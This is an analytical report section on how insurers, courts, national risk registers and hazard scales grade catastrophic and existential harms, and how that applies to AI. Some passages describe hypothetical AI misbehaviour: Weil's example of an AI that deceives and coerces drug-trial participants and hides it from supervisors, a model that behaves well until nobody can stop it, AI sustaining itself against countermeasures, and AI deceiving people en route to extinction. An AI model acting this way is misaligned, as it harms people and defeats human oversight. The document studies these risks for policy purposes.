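Another limit is how much insurers can pay before they become insolvent. By Trout's figures, American property and liability insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which they also need for hurricanes and car crashes. If insurance runs out, victims can recover only what the AI company can pay. In 2025 Trout thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could absorb a $20 billion liability, but many smaller developers could not. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity for a catastrophic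 AI incident.

### State backstops

Governments sometimes pay for losses that insurers won't cover. Trout and colleagues describe three tiers of coverage for American nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act. Insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government takes on the rest.

The US terrorism scheme began because insurers retreated from terrorism risk after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trout and colleagues put the cost of those attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, with only $56 billion of that from lives and property. They attribute most of the rest to fear, and think the insurers' retreat made it worse. Airlines and builders whose loans required terrorism cover could no longer get it, so flights stopped and major construction projects halted. A model limited to direct damage would have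 left out more than 60 per cent of the loss.

Under the terrorism scheme, the federal government shares large losses with insurers, but neither has to pay for insured losses above $100 billion a year. The House of Representatives voted in June 2026 to extend the scheme through 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*), but it was still awaiting reauthorisation in September (Hemenway, 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*).

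### Lloyd's scenarios

Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies avoid policy limits by estimating what a disaster would cost the whole economy instead of what insurers would pay. For each of nine hypothetical but plausible scenarios, Lloyd's reports the loss of economic output across 107 countries over five years at three levels of severity: major, severe and extreme. The headline figure is a weighted average of the three.

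The table's pandemic figures come from Lloyd's (2024), the weather figures from Claims Journal (2023), the cyberattack figures from Infosecurity Magazine, and the solar storm figures from Insurance Business' *Solar storm could result in US$17 billion global economic loss*.

| Scenario | Weighted average | Major | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pandemic | $13.6 trillion | $7.3 trillion | $41.7 trillion |
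| Food and water shocks from extreme weather | $5 trillion | $3 trillion | $17.6 trillion |
| Cyberattack on a major payment system | $3.5 trillion | $2.2 trillion | $16 trillion |
| Solar storm | $2.4 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $9.1 trillion |

Every average is much closer to the mildest case than to the extreme one, so the weights must heavily favour milder events. The headline figure for a pandemic does not show that one could cost three times as much.

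Lloyd's also gives an expected loss for some of the scenarios, which weights the loss by its likelihood. A large volcanic eruption would cost $1.6 trillion, but Lloyd's puts the expected loss at $14 billion, which implies a likelihood of about 0.9 per cent. For the solar storm, the expected loss is $17 billion and the implied likelihood is about 0.7 per cent.

The losses in these scenarios far exceed what any insurance policy covers, but the world economy survives them all. Wells (2024) reported that the modellers based the pandemic scenario on historical pandemics. Its extreme version costs 6.4 per cent of global output over five years. On those figures, five years of global output come to about $650 trillion. Human extinction at the start of the period would eliminate all of that output and so score only about 16 times as badly as the extreme pandemic.

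The five-year window also leaves out whether the economy recovers afterward. Two disasters that each halved the world's output for five years would get the same score, even if the economy then recovered from one but never from the other.

### What a total loss assumes

Insurance pays to restore something or to compensate someone for losing it. Its closest category to irreversible harm is the total loss, an item that is beyond repair or would cost more to repair than it is worth. A crushed car is a total loss, but a dented cruise ship is not, even if repairing it costs more than a thousand cars. Insurers already grade whether something is repairable separately from how much the damage costs, which none of the AI companies' frameworks does.

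They can do this because the rest of the world is still intact. The owner of the crushed car can use the money to buy another. A death is permanent, but life insurance pays survivors who can spend the money. After a disaster that killed 95 per cent of humanity, a survivor with valid policies on dead relatives might find no insurer to pay them, no court to enforce them and very little to buy.

Insurers also limit how long they will pay for a slow recovery. A business interruption policy typically replaces lost income until the business recovers or an agreed period, such as 12 or 24 months, ends. The insurer pays the same amount for lost income whether a factory reopens the day after that period or never reopens. If people permanently lost control of their institutions to AI systems while the economy kept growing, there might be no insured loss.

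### Proposals for insuring AI catastrophes

Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030, if the industry shares data and develops common standards. For larger disasters, they propose a tower of cover from several sources. AI companies would cover each other through a mutual, a non-profit insurer that they own. Outside investors could buy catastrophe bonds, and would lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happened. But these bonds are expensive and supply only about 0.5 per cent of cover in the cyber market. The government would pay for losses above the tower, as it does for nuclear accidents, and could demand security measures or premiums in return.

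A mutual insurer might do more to prevent disasters than to pay for them. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026) expect such an insurer to enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research, because its members' money would be at stake. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which presumably stands to gain if AI insurance grows.

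The US government already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that it run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks as a cheaper first step. Insurers would then have to put a figure on each scenario, which the AI companies' frameworks don't do.

Trout accepts that "literally existential risks" are commercially uninsurable, but argues that insurance could still reduce them. If the same failures cause both large catastrophes and existential ones, an insurer that works to prevent large catastrophes will also help prevent existential ones. A shared cause seems plausible for a laboratory with poor security, which would probably have small accidents before a large one, but less plausible for a model that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

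Trout also suggests that a government could charge premiums for disasters too large for private insurers to cover. For an existential risk, the government could never pay out, so the premium would in effect be a tax on the risk, and the revenue could fund safety work.

### Weil's damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes using the courts to make companies pay for uninsurable risks. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. A verdict after such a catastrophe would bankrupt the company, or there might be no working court to deliver one. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' own losses, after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse.

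*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial, deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants receives another $20 million.

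Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators act, partly because it can't deal adequately with very large harms. Weil agrees that current law can't, and names two obstacles to changing it. American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the victims' losses. The second obstacle looks especially serious, because the Supreme Court has indicated that few awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks courts or legislatures could reform the rules. Liability has also gained political support since 2024. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the Trump administration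 has embraced it as a way to enforce AI safety.

The proposal also depends on near misses. Weil acknowledges that a developer has little reason to fear punitive damages if its system is unlikely to cause a small accident before a catastrophe. Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. Weil would add compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, so a company would pay for the risk as soon as it deployed the model. A company that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy. For risks far above $20 billion, this could amount to a ban.

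Trout and colleagues like the Price-Anderson system for nuclear power because it brought private insurers into the market and kept nuclear companies responsible for the first layers of loss. Weil objects that it caps those companies' liability. He argues that engineers know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the risk of the largest disasters too. The curve in the example above supports his concern about incentives. A developer whose liability stopped at $200 billion would ignore 90 per cent of the expected loss in the tail, unless the government charged for the rest or imposed its own safety rules.

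Putting a price on the largest disasters is harder than Weil's example suggests. He answers that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury at least gets to see how a system failed. This is a good answer for a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. But even at a modest $10 million per life, the loss from extinction would be $83,000 trillion, without counting future generations. A one-in-41-million chance of extinction would then justify the same $2 billion award, and no jury could tell such a chance from zero.

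## How do government risk registers score the worst disasters?

Governments have to deal with whatever disasters happen, so many keep a national risk register, which lists possible emergencies and scores how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. The British register has five grades of harm, and the top one begins at just over 1,000 deaths. That is slightly below OpenAI's severity floor of thousands of deaths, where its strictest rules start, so all disasters above that floor would get the same grade of harm on the British register.

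### The UK register

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, is the public version of a classified assessment. It covers 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, including floods, terrorist attacks and power cuts.

The UK government scores one version of each risk, the reasonable worst-case scenario. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) describes this as the worst plausible version once officials have excluded "highly unlikely extremes". An older method document, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, explains that if departments chose their own scenarios freely, the register might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

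The register's pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill, and the 2023 edition put the resulting deaths at up to 840,000. A pandemic that killed a third of the country would be far less likely, and the register doesn't score it. The register leaves out this most extreme version before anyone assigns a grade, so even a scale with no upper limit wouldn't capture it.

Officials then estimate the chance that the scenario happens at least once in five years, or in two years for attacks and other malicious risks. They also judge its impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, people's behaviour, security, international order and the environment. They score each dimension from 0 to 5 based on the scope, scale and duration of the harm. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives example bands for three measures.

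| Grade | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The casualty bands overlap slightly in the original. The death bands appear unchanged in the latest edition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the 2026 "moderate" grade as up to 200 deaths and hundreds of millions of pounds, which matches the row above.

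A fatal incident at California's floor of just over 50 deaths or serious injuries would fall in grade 3. OpenAI's floor is in grade 5 by either its death figure or its financial figure.

The government combines the seven scores into one but hasn't published a formula. Its 2026 guide describes the overall impact as "driven by the most severe consequences", which suggests that one very high score can be enough to make the overall score high.

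### What shares the top grade

The top grade of the 2026 matrix has six entries. Four are a pandemic, a failure of water infrastructure, a national power outage, and larger-scale attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The guide lists the other two only by number, but going by the order of the 2025 list, they are an accident at a British nuclear site and a release of radiation from a foreign one.

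The pandemic and the water failure are also the most likely of the six, as BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) points out. The government gives a pandemic a 5 to 25 per cent chance over five years and puts the water failure in the same cell of the matrix.

In the 2025 matrix, however, the water failure was in grade 1. The government moved it to grade 5 after further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than expected. The published grade alone therefore doesn't show whether a risk is in grade 5 because hundreds of thousands of people would die or because people would lose running water.

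The entry for larger-scale attacks is less informative, because the government groups several sensitive scenarios together and plots their average. An attack that killed 2,000 people and one that killed two million would both score 5 for deaths, so their average would also be 5.

### Scoring 2,000 deaths and 20 million

A nerve agent that killed 2,000 people in a British city would score 5 for deaths, because the toll is above 1,000. An engineered virus that killed 20 million people, nearly 30% of the UK's population, would get the same score.

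The two events could still score differently on the other dimensions. For example, the nerve agent might score 5 for human welfare, 4 each for behaviour and security, 3 for the economy, and 2 each for essential services, international order and the environment, which averages 22 ÷ 7, or 3.1. The virus might score 2 for the environment and 5 for everything else, which averages 32 ÷ 7, or 4.6. A register that averaged its dimensions would therefore show part of the difference, while one that used only the highest score would give both events a 5.

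The upper limits of the death bands are 8, 40, 200 and 1,000, each five times the one before. The last column of this table shows what the grades would be if the government had continued this pattern past grade 4.

| Deaths | Actual grade | Grade with more bands |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 840,000 (the 2023 pandemic scenario) | 5 | 9 |
| 20 million | 5 | 11 |
| 69 million (everyone in the UK) | 5 | 11 |
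| 7.9 billion (95 per cent of humanity) | 5 | 14 |
| 8.3 billion (everyone) | 5 | 14 |

Nine more grades would cover every possible death toll. They would put six grades between the nerve agent and the virus, but none between a country that has lost 20 million people and one with nobody left. They also wouldn't separate near-extinction from extinction, because that requires counting survivors.

Even the longer scale would understate a global disaster, because the UK scores mainly domestic harm. In 2026, the register puts a "nuclear miscalculation" that doesn't involve the UK or its allies in grade 4, below the loss of drinking water. That ranking may be sensible for a British emergency planner, who has to keep Britons fed and supplied after either event, but it would be a very odd ranking of how bad the two events are.

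### Where AI appears

AI doesn't have a grade in the register. The UK government divides risks into acute ones, which are distinct events that need an emergency response, and chronic ones, which gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life, and it counts AI as chronic. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (July 2025) covers 26 chronic risks and lists AI under technology and cybersecurity.

The government separated the two groups because it found that estimates of probability and impact work less well for systemic, long-lasting risks. For chronic risks, it instead uses futures and systems thinking to help officials consider how those risks might affect their own policy areas. This seems reasonable for a risk like an ageing population, which has no start date and no single worst case. But it also means that the risks most likely to cause slow and permanent change are not scored on the five-grade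 scale. A gradual, permanent handover of power to AI systems would fit the government's description of a chronic risk almost exactly.

AI can still affect the grades of other risks. Since the 2026 update, the departments responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, could make it worse. The guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can automate, speed up and make accessible to less skilled attackers. The government has also added entries for cyberattacks on water and data infrastructure, for the failure of widely used digital systems, and for interference in democracy.

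A sudden loss of control over a powerful AI system would seem to be an acute risk, because it would be a distinct event requiring an emergency response, but the 2025 register did not list it.

### Critics of the method

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best evidence for critics of the register. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), by the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, noted that the government had projected "100 fatalities", a figure from the 2017 register's scenario for a new infectious disease. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. On today's scale, the scenario would be grade 3 and the pandemic grade 5.

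The register's failure was narrower than this suggests. The committee also noted that the government had ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority risks for a decade. It expected any large pandemic to be influenza and outbreaks of new diseases to stay small. The influenza scenario received the top grade, as intended, but the disease that arrived fell under the separate entry for new diseases.

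The committee found a "bias against low likelihood-high impact risks" and thought the process also missed long-term risks and risks that trigger one another. It doubted that likelihood and impact scores were a sound way to set priorities, because they could create false confidence. It wanted the government to rely less on forecasting particular disasters and more on general resilience, the ability to cope with many kinds of shock.

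In *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to that inquiry, Hilton defined extreme risks as those that could kill thousands of people, harm tens of thousands, or cause "significant long lasting damage". The two figures are close to the lower bounds of the register's top grade. The third condition could include a harm that kills few people but lasts for generations, which none of the register's published bands would cover.

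The Cabinet Office asked engineers to review the risk assessment method it used in 2019, and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* sets out lessons from that review. The academy recommended that decisions depend more on impact and preparedness and less on likelihood, that assessors use several scenarios for a risk, and that they review each risk as often as it changes instead of on a fixed timetable.

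Its advice on impact makes the lack of an upper limit on grade 5 matter more. Planners can use likelihood to tell two grade 5 risks apart, but the less weight they give it, the more they have to rely on the impact score, which is the same for both.

### What the government changed

In March 2022, the UK Government replied to the Lords in *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*, agreeing with the "spirit" of their report. The academy reports that the government adopted many of its recommendations in the assessment for 2021 and 2022.

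Several later changes follow the critics' advice. The government used to assess risks two years ahead, and in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) a committee member complained that planners rarely looked further. It now assesses non-malicious risks over five years. Officials update risks as evidence changes and add scenarios when a variation of a risk would need substantially different plans. The separate analysis of chronic risks answers another complaint. The Cabinet Office also co-chairs "catastrophic risk boards" with the responsible departments, according to the UK Government's update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry.

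The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* concluded that most British plans are largely out of date because they deal with one emergency at a time, rather than several that happen together or cause each other. Collapse would probably involve several linked emergencies, with food, power and public order failing in turn.

None of these reforms adds a grade above 5. More scenarios might help a little, since planners could describe a moderate pandemic and a much worse one, but both would get the same impact score if each killed more than 1,000 people.

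### The Dutch and Swiss alternatives

The Netherlands also uses five grades, but it sets a higher threshold for the top one and pays more attention to political harm. A network of research institutes produces the Dutch assessment. The most recent full edition, the *Government-wide Risk Analysis* of 2022, scores each scenario against criteria for six national interests, including ecological security and social and political stability. The top grade for deaths begins at 10,000, and each grade below it covers a tenfold range.

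The Netherlands has about 18 million people, so the top grade still covers everything from a disaster that kills one person in 1,800 to one that kills everybody. But the Dutch method combines the criteria in a weighted sum, so a disaster that is catastrophic on many criteria scores higher than one that is catastrophic on only one. A permanent handover of power to AI systems could be graded catastrophic for damage to the democratic constitutional order, which is one of the criteria, even if nobody died. Its overall score might stay modest, though, because it would do little harm to health or income.

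Switzerland has no top grade for a disaster's total harm. In *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland* (2020), the Federal Office for Civil Protection measures each scenario with 12 indicators, such as deaths, damaged ecosystems and loss of confidence in the state. It converts each harm into Swiss francs, using an estimate of what society would pay to avoid one more unit of it, and adds up the amounts. The office plots the total on a logarithmic axis.

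If, for example, preventing a death is valued at 5 million francs, 2,000 deaths come to 10 billion francs and 20 million deaths, more than twice the Swiss population, come to 100 trillion. The scale therefore keeps the full ratio of 10,000 to one. Converting harms to francs also makes it possible to compare a blackout that kills few people with a smaller disaster that kills many, which the other two registers can't do. But the conversion depends on exchange rates that people may reasonably reject, such as the one between lives and trust in government.

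The Swiss method measures ecological damage in square kilometres multiplied by years. If a chemical spill ruins 100 square kilometres of wetland, the damage is 1,000 square-kilometre-years if the wetland recovers in ten years and 5,000 if it takes 50. If the wetland never recovers, the damage has no limit, and the analyst must choose when to stop counting. With a cut-off of 100 years, the permanent loss would score 10,000, only twice as much as the 50-year loss.

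| | UK | Netherlands | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths at which the top grade begins | More than 1,000 | More than 10,000 | No top grade |
| How the method combines harms | The most severe consequences drive the score | Weighted sum | Total in francs |
| Duration | Part of each dimension's score | Part of some criteria, such as loss of basic necessities | Multiplied by the area or number of people affected |
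| Recovery | No separate score | No separate score | Counts through costs and lost time |
| Lasting environmental loss | Part of one dimension in seven | A criterion for long-term damage | Area multiplied by years |

All three methods give longer disasters higher scores, up to a point, but none treats irreversible loss as a different kind of harm.

The Swiss scale could in principle record the end of the country, but the office compares risks using less severe scenarios, as Britain does. The office describes each hazard at three intensities, "significant", "major" and "extreme", and bases its comparison on the "major" one. In 2020 it ranked a long electricity shortage as the greatest risk.

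### The American exception

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, calls for an assessment of risks starting at roughly the highest severity these registers cover. The Act defines two levels of risk. A "global catastrophic risk" is the risk of events that would significantly harm civilisation or set it back worldwide, and an "existential risk" is the potential for an outcome that results in human extinction.

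This scale separates recoverable disasters from extinction more clearly than any of the company frameworks. But it puts every outcome with survivors on the lower level, including a permanent collapse and a permanent loss of self-government, which are both existential catastrophes by Ord's definition.

The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to report on these risks after a year and then every ten years. The report must cover very unlikely threats and estimate the total risk over the next 30 years, six times the period Britain uses for accidents and natural hazards. Congress also required separate estimates of likelihood and consequences, which would let readers see whether a threat ranks high because it is probable or because its consequences would be enormous.

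*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, covers six threats: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. It reviews existing research on how likely each threat is, what it could do, how uncertain the evidence is and how the risk might change over the next decade. Besides deaths, the consequences it considers include unstable societies, damaged ecosystems and reduced human capabilities.

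RAND found that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably continue to rise. It treated AI partly as something that could increase the dangers of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It was much less certain about AI than about asteroids, whose sizes and orbits astronomers can measure. This treatment of AI is more useful than a single grade, which would imply knowledge that nobody has. But RAND organised its work by threat, so it doesn't give policymakers separate figures for how much of the danger from AI comes from extinction and how much from disasters that humanity would survive.

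In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They found that killing everyone would be extremely difficult in each case, largely because people are numerous, widespread and adaptable, but they couldn't rule it out. An AI system would need to intend extinction, gain control of important physical systems, deceive or persuade people, and keep operating without human maintenance.

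These conditions show why it is useful to assess extinction separately. A system that depended on human technicians might cause a global catastrophe but would have trouble causing human extinction. By testing whether AI systems can maintain their own power supply and hardware, an assessor would learn a good deal about the risk of extinction but little about the risk of 2,000 deaths.

### Why registers stop where they do

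National registers help governments prepare for emergencies. The UK uses its scenarios to plan for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or contaminated land, and then builds stockpiles, trains responders and sets up local plans. A hospital planner can look up the pandemic scenario to see how many beds it would require, and doesn't need a finer grade. The grade only helps officials compare risks and explain them to the public.

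This is a fair defence of the 1,000-death limit. AI companies can't rely on it as much, because their frameworks seldom describe scenarios with estimated death tolls that readers could consult instead of the grade.

Risk registers also leave out some disasters because they are too unlikely. The older British method document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released set a minimum chance of about 1 in 100,000 a year. An asteroid a kilometre wide, large enough to affect the whole world, hits the Earth roughly once in 500,000 years and would fall below that minimum.

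A probability threshold like the old British minimum, about 1 in 100,000 a year, might not exclude extinction caused by AI. The median superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave AI extinction a 0.38 per cent chance by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the British minimum. The same forecasters' figure for extinction through nuclear war works out at about 1 in 105,000 a year, just below the minimum. Officials might still reject an AI extinction scenario as implausible or as something other than a civil emergency.

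If the government did include human extinction, the five-year chance would be about 0.02 per cent. Extinction would have the lowest grade for likelihood and the same grade for impact as a failure of the water supply, which is far more likely, so anyone who set priorities from the matrix would put the water supply first.

That order might be right for a department that plans emergency responses, because tankers and bottled water can save lives when the water supply fails, but no stockpile would help after extinction. The only useful work on extinction is prevention, and much of that falls to the people who decide whether to build the dangerous system.

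## Which hazard scales go beyond a single top grade?

Astronomers grade asteroid impacts far beyond the 1,000 deaths at which the British register stops, because they can estimate an asteroid's energy before it hits. Other hazard scales separate permanent damage from repairable damage, or have no highest grade. Since 2025 several researchers have proposed scales for AI that do one or the other.

### Asteroids

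The International Astronomical Union adopted the Torino scale in 1999 to help astronomers explain possible impacts to the public. The scale runs from 0 to 10. An object's level depends on how likely it is to hit Earth and how much damage it could do, which astronomers judge by its kinetic energy. Levels 0 to 2 cover objects that are too small to matter or very unlikely to hit. Levels 3 to 10 combine three sizes of destruction with different degrees of certainty.

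| Possible destruction | Collision uncertain | Collision certain |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 3 | 8 |
| Regional | 4 or 5 | 9 |
| Global | 6 or 7 | 10 |

*The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (Binzel, 2000) uses levels 8 to 10 for certain collisions, meaning those with a probability above 99 per cent. Level 8 is for "localized destruction", level 9 for "unprecedented regional devastation", and level 10 for a climatic catastrophe that "may threaten the future of civilization as we know it". An impact that destroyed one city would therefore be two grades below one that threatened civilisation.

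The right-hand column is a true severity scale because the probability is the same throughout, but the full scale mixes severity with probability. For example, an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of killing two billion people would be at level 6 or 7, while one certain to kill 10,000 would be at level 8, although the first has 100,000 times the expected death toll.

Level 10 also has no upper limit. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide has 125 times the energy of one 2 kilometres wide at the same speed and density. Humanity might recover from the smaller impact but not from the larger one, and both would be rated level 10.

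NASA's wording connects some grades to decisions. Governments may need contingency plans for a level 5 encounter, a regional threat, if it is less than ten years away, and for a level 6 encounter, a global threat, up to thirty years ahead. Google's "alert thresholds" also give early warning, but the warning doesn't come earlier for larger harms.

Specialists also use the Palermo scale, which Steven Chesley, Paul Chodas and Milani, Valsecchi and Yeomans (2002) proposed. It compares a possible impact with the background risk, the chance that an object at least as large will hit the Earth at random before the same date. New Space Economy gives the formula as

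P = log₁₀(p ÷ (f × T)), where f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8).

Here p is the chance of the impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, E is its energy in megatons, and f is the yearly background rate. A value of 0 means the impact is exactly as likely as the background risk, and each additional point means it is ten times more likely.

For a 1,000-megaton impact 50 years away, the background risk is about 0.6 per cent. The impact's value is −1.8 if it has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening and 2.2 if it is certain. A certain impact of 100 million megatons, roughly the energy of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, has a value of 6.2. The scale therefore has no top grade, but very different threats can have the same value. A one-in-10,000 chance of the 100-million-megaton impact has the same value, 2.2, as a certain 1,000-megaton impact.

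Both scales depend on a mechanism that scientists understand. In a hypothetical exercise, NASA (2026) used an asteroid's properties and path to model how it would break up in the atmosphere, then estimated the blast, heat and tsunami and the number of people affected. AI has no equivalent of energy. The closest candidate is the amount of computation used to train an AI model, which developers can measure before release and which EU law already uses to presume systemic risk. But nobody has a model that estimates deaths from computation. An AI version of the Palermo scale would also need a background rate of AI catastrophes, which can't be estimated from past events because there have been none.

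### Nuclear accidents

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) also has a physical measure, but the scale stops at level 7. Experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency developed it in 1989, and each level is meant to be ten times as severe as the one below, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?*. Level 7 is for "a major release of radioactive material with widespread health and environmental effects". Dalton (2011) reported in *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7* that Japan provisionally raised the Fukushima accident from level 5 to level 7 a month after it began. Only Chernobyl had been rated level 7 before.

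Japan's nuclear regulator estimated at the time that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactivity as Chernobyl. Lower on the INES scale, a tenfold difference would be worth a whole level, but both accidents are rated level 7, the highest. Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2013) puts the start of level 7 at a release equivalent to several tens of thousands of terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131. Chernobyl released roughly a hundred times that amount, so INES could have had two more levels without any new science. Its designers wanted a tool for communicating with the public, and seven levels may be enough for that.

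In 2011, David Smythe proposed a replacement, the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale. Smythe explains in *Nuclear accidents* that it works like an earthquake scale. The magnitude is the logarithm of the radioactivity released into the air, so it can take decimal values and has no upper limit. Smythe puts Chernobyl at 8.0 and Fukushima at 7.5, which means Chernobyl released about three times as much radioactivity. The regulator's early estimate of the gap was larger.

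Smythe's list also puts the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania at 7.9, above Fukushima, although INES has it at level 5 and most studies have found little or no effect on health. Smythe disputes those studies and thinks officials suppressed evidence of harm, but accepts that the size of a release doesn't always match its impact. Scores on a scale of AI ability wouldn't always match impact either.

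Among 33 accidents, Smythe found none between magnitudes 5.2 and 7.3, a gap of more than a hundredfold. Smythe suggests that accidents beyond a certain size may escalate out of control and become catastrophes. This is a guess, because only four accidents were above the gap, but the point where a process escalates out of control would be a natural boundary between grades. For AI, that point might be when a model can keep itself running despite active countermeasures.

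### Grading by recovery

The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, distinguishes environmental harm in its two highest severity categories only by whether it is reversible. "Irreversible significant environmental impact" is catastrophic, the top category, and "reversible significant environmental impact" is critical, the one below.

The difference can change who decides whether to accept a risk. The standard combines severity with probability to give a risk level. If a hazard has an "occasional" probability, irreversible damage makes it a high risk and reversible damage makes it a serious one. Accepting a high risk requires a more senior official than accepting a serious one. An AI company could copy this rule without measuring the size of the harm, for instance by requiring its board to approve any release that could cause irreversible damage.

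The military's top category begins at a single death or $10 million of loss and has no upper limit, so it covers both a crash that kills one pilot and the end of civilisation.

The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *National Emergency Risk Assessment Guidelines Handbook* (2020) instead measures deaths as a share of the "population of interest". The top grade, "catastrophic", begins at one death in 10,000 people, and each boundary below that is a tenth of the one above it. Twenty-five deaths are therefore "catastrophic" in a city of 250,000 people but "minor" in a national assessment covering 28 million, where the top grade begins at 2,800 deaths.

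If the population of interest were all of humanity, the top grade would begin at 830,000 deaths. A scale based on shares of a population also has a natural upper limit of 100%. Splitting the top grade into four tenfold bands would cover every toll up to extinction.

The guidelines grade environmental damage by how well nature can recover. After minor damage, an ecosystem recovers with little or no help. Recovery from significant damage takes extra resources, and recovery from severe damage takes a major programme that may never bring back the original ecosystem. "Permanent destruction" means that "the pre-emergency condition cannot be restored", and at the national level it is catastrophic if it affects a nationally recognised species or ecosystem. Whether a loss is permanent also depends on the area being assessed. If a species dies out in one region but survives elsewhere, the loss may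 be catastrophic for the region and much less severe for the country.

For communities, the guidelines come even closer to a scale of recoverability.

| Grade | What the community needs to function again | Who leaves permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | A different use of its existing resources | Nobody |
| Minor | Some outside resources | Nobody |
| Moderate | Significant outside resources | Some people |
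| Major | Extraordinary outside resources | A significant number |
| Catastrophic | Nothing would be enough: its social ties are "irreparably broken" | Everyone |

Emergency planners can apply this table because they know roughly what help is available and have seen towns recover or fail to. It works less well for a global disaster, because humanity has no outside help and the three middle grades would disappear. An AI version would have to measure what survivors could rebuild on their own, for example by counting how many people still had working farms, power stations and courts.

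The guidelines would also miss a peaceful and permanent handover of power to AI systems. They grade harm to government by whether governing bodies can still deliver their core functions. If the AI systems kept hospitals open and paid pensions, the guidelines would rate the harm to government "insignificant".

### Severity scales for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes six harm levels, four of which cover death tolls above 700. It adapts a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, which traces how a failure could lead to harm and estimates the probability and severity of that harm.

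| Level | Deaths | One of the examples | Largest toll ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1–20 | A bad multi-car crash | 20 |
| 2, tragic | 20–700 | A plane crash | 35 |
| 3, severe | 700–40,000 | The 9/11 attacks | 57 |
| 4, devastating | 40,000–3.5 million | The Iraq War | 88 |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million–500 million | The Second World War | 143 |
| 6, globally catastrophic | More than 500 million | A third world war | 17, if everyone dies |

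The boundaries between levels are rounded products of successive Fibonacci numbers, starting with 21, 21 × 34 and 21 × 34 × 55. Wisakanto and colleagues chose widening steps because harm from AI could cascade through society, and they started at 21 to give practical levels. The boundaries aren't based on data about AI harm, but assessors could still use them. OpenAI's floor would be in level 3 and COVID-19 in level 5.

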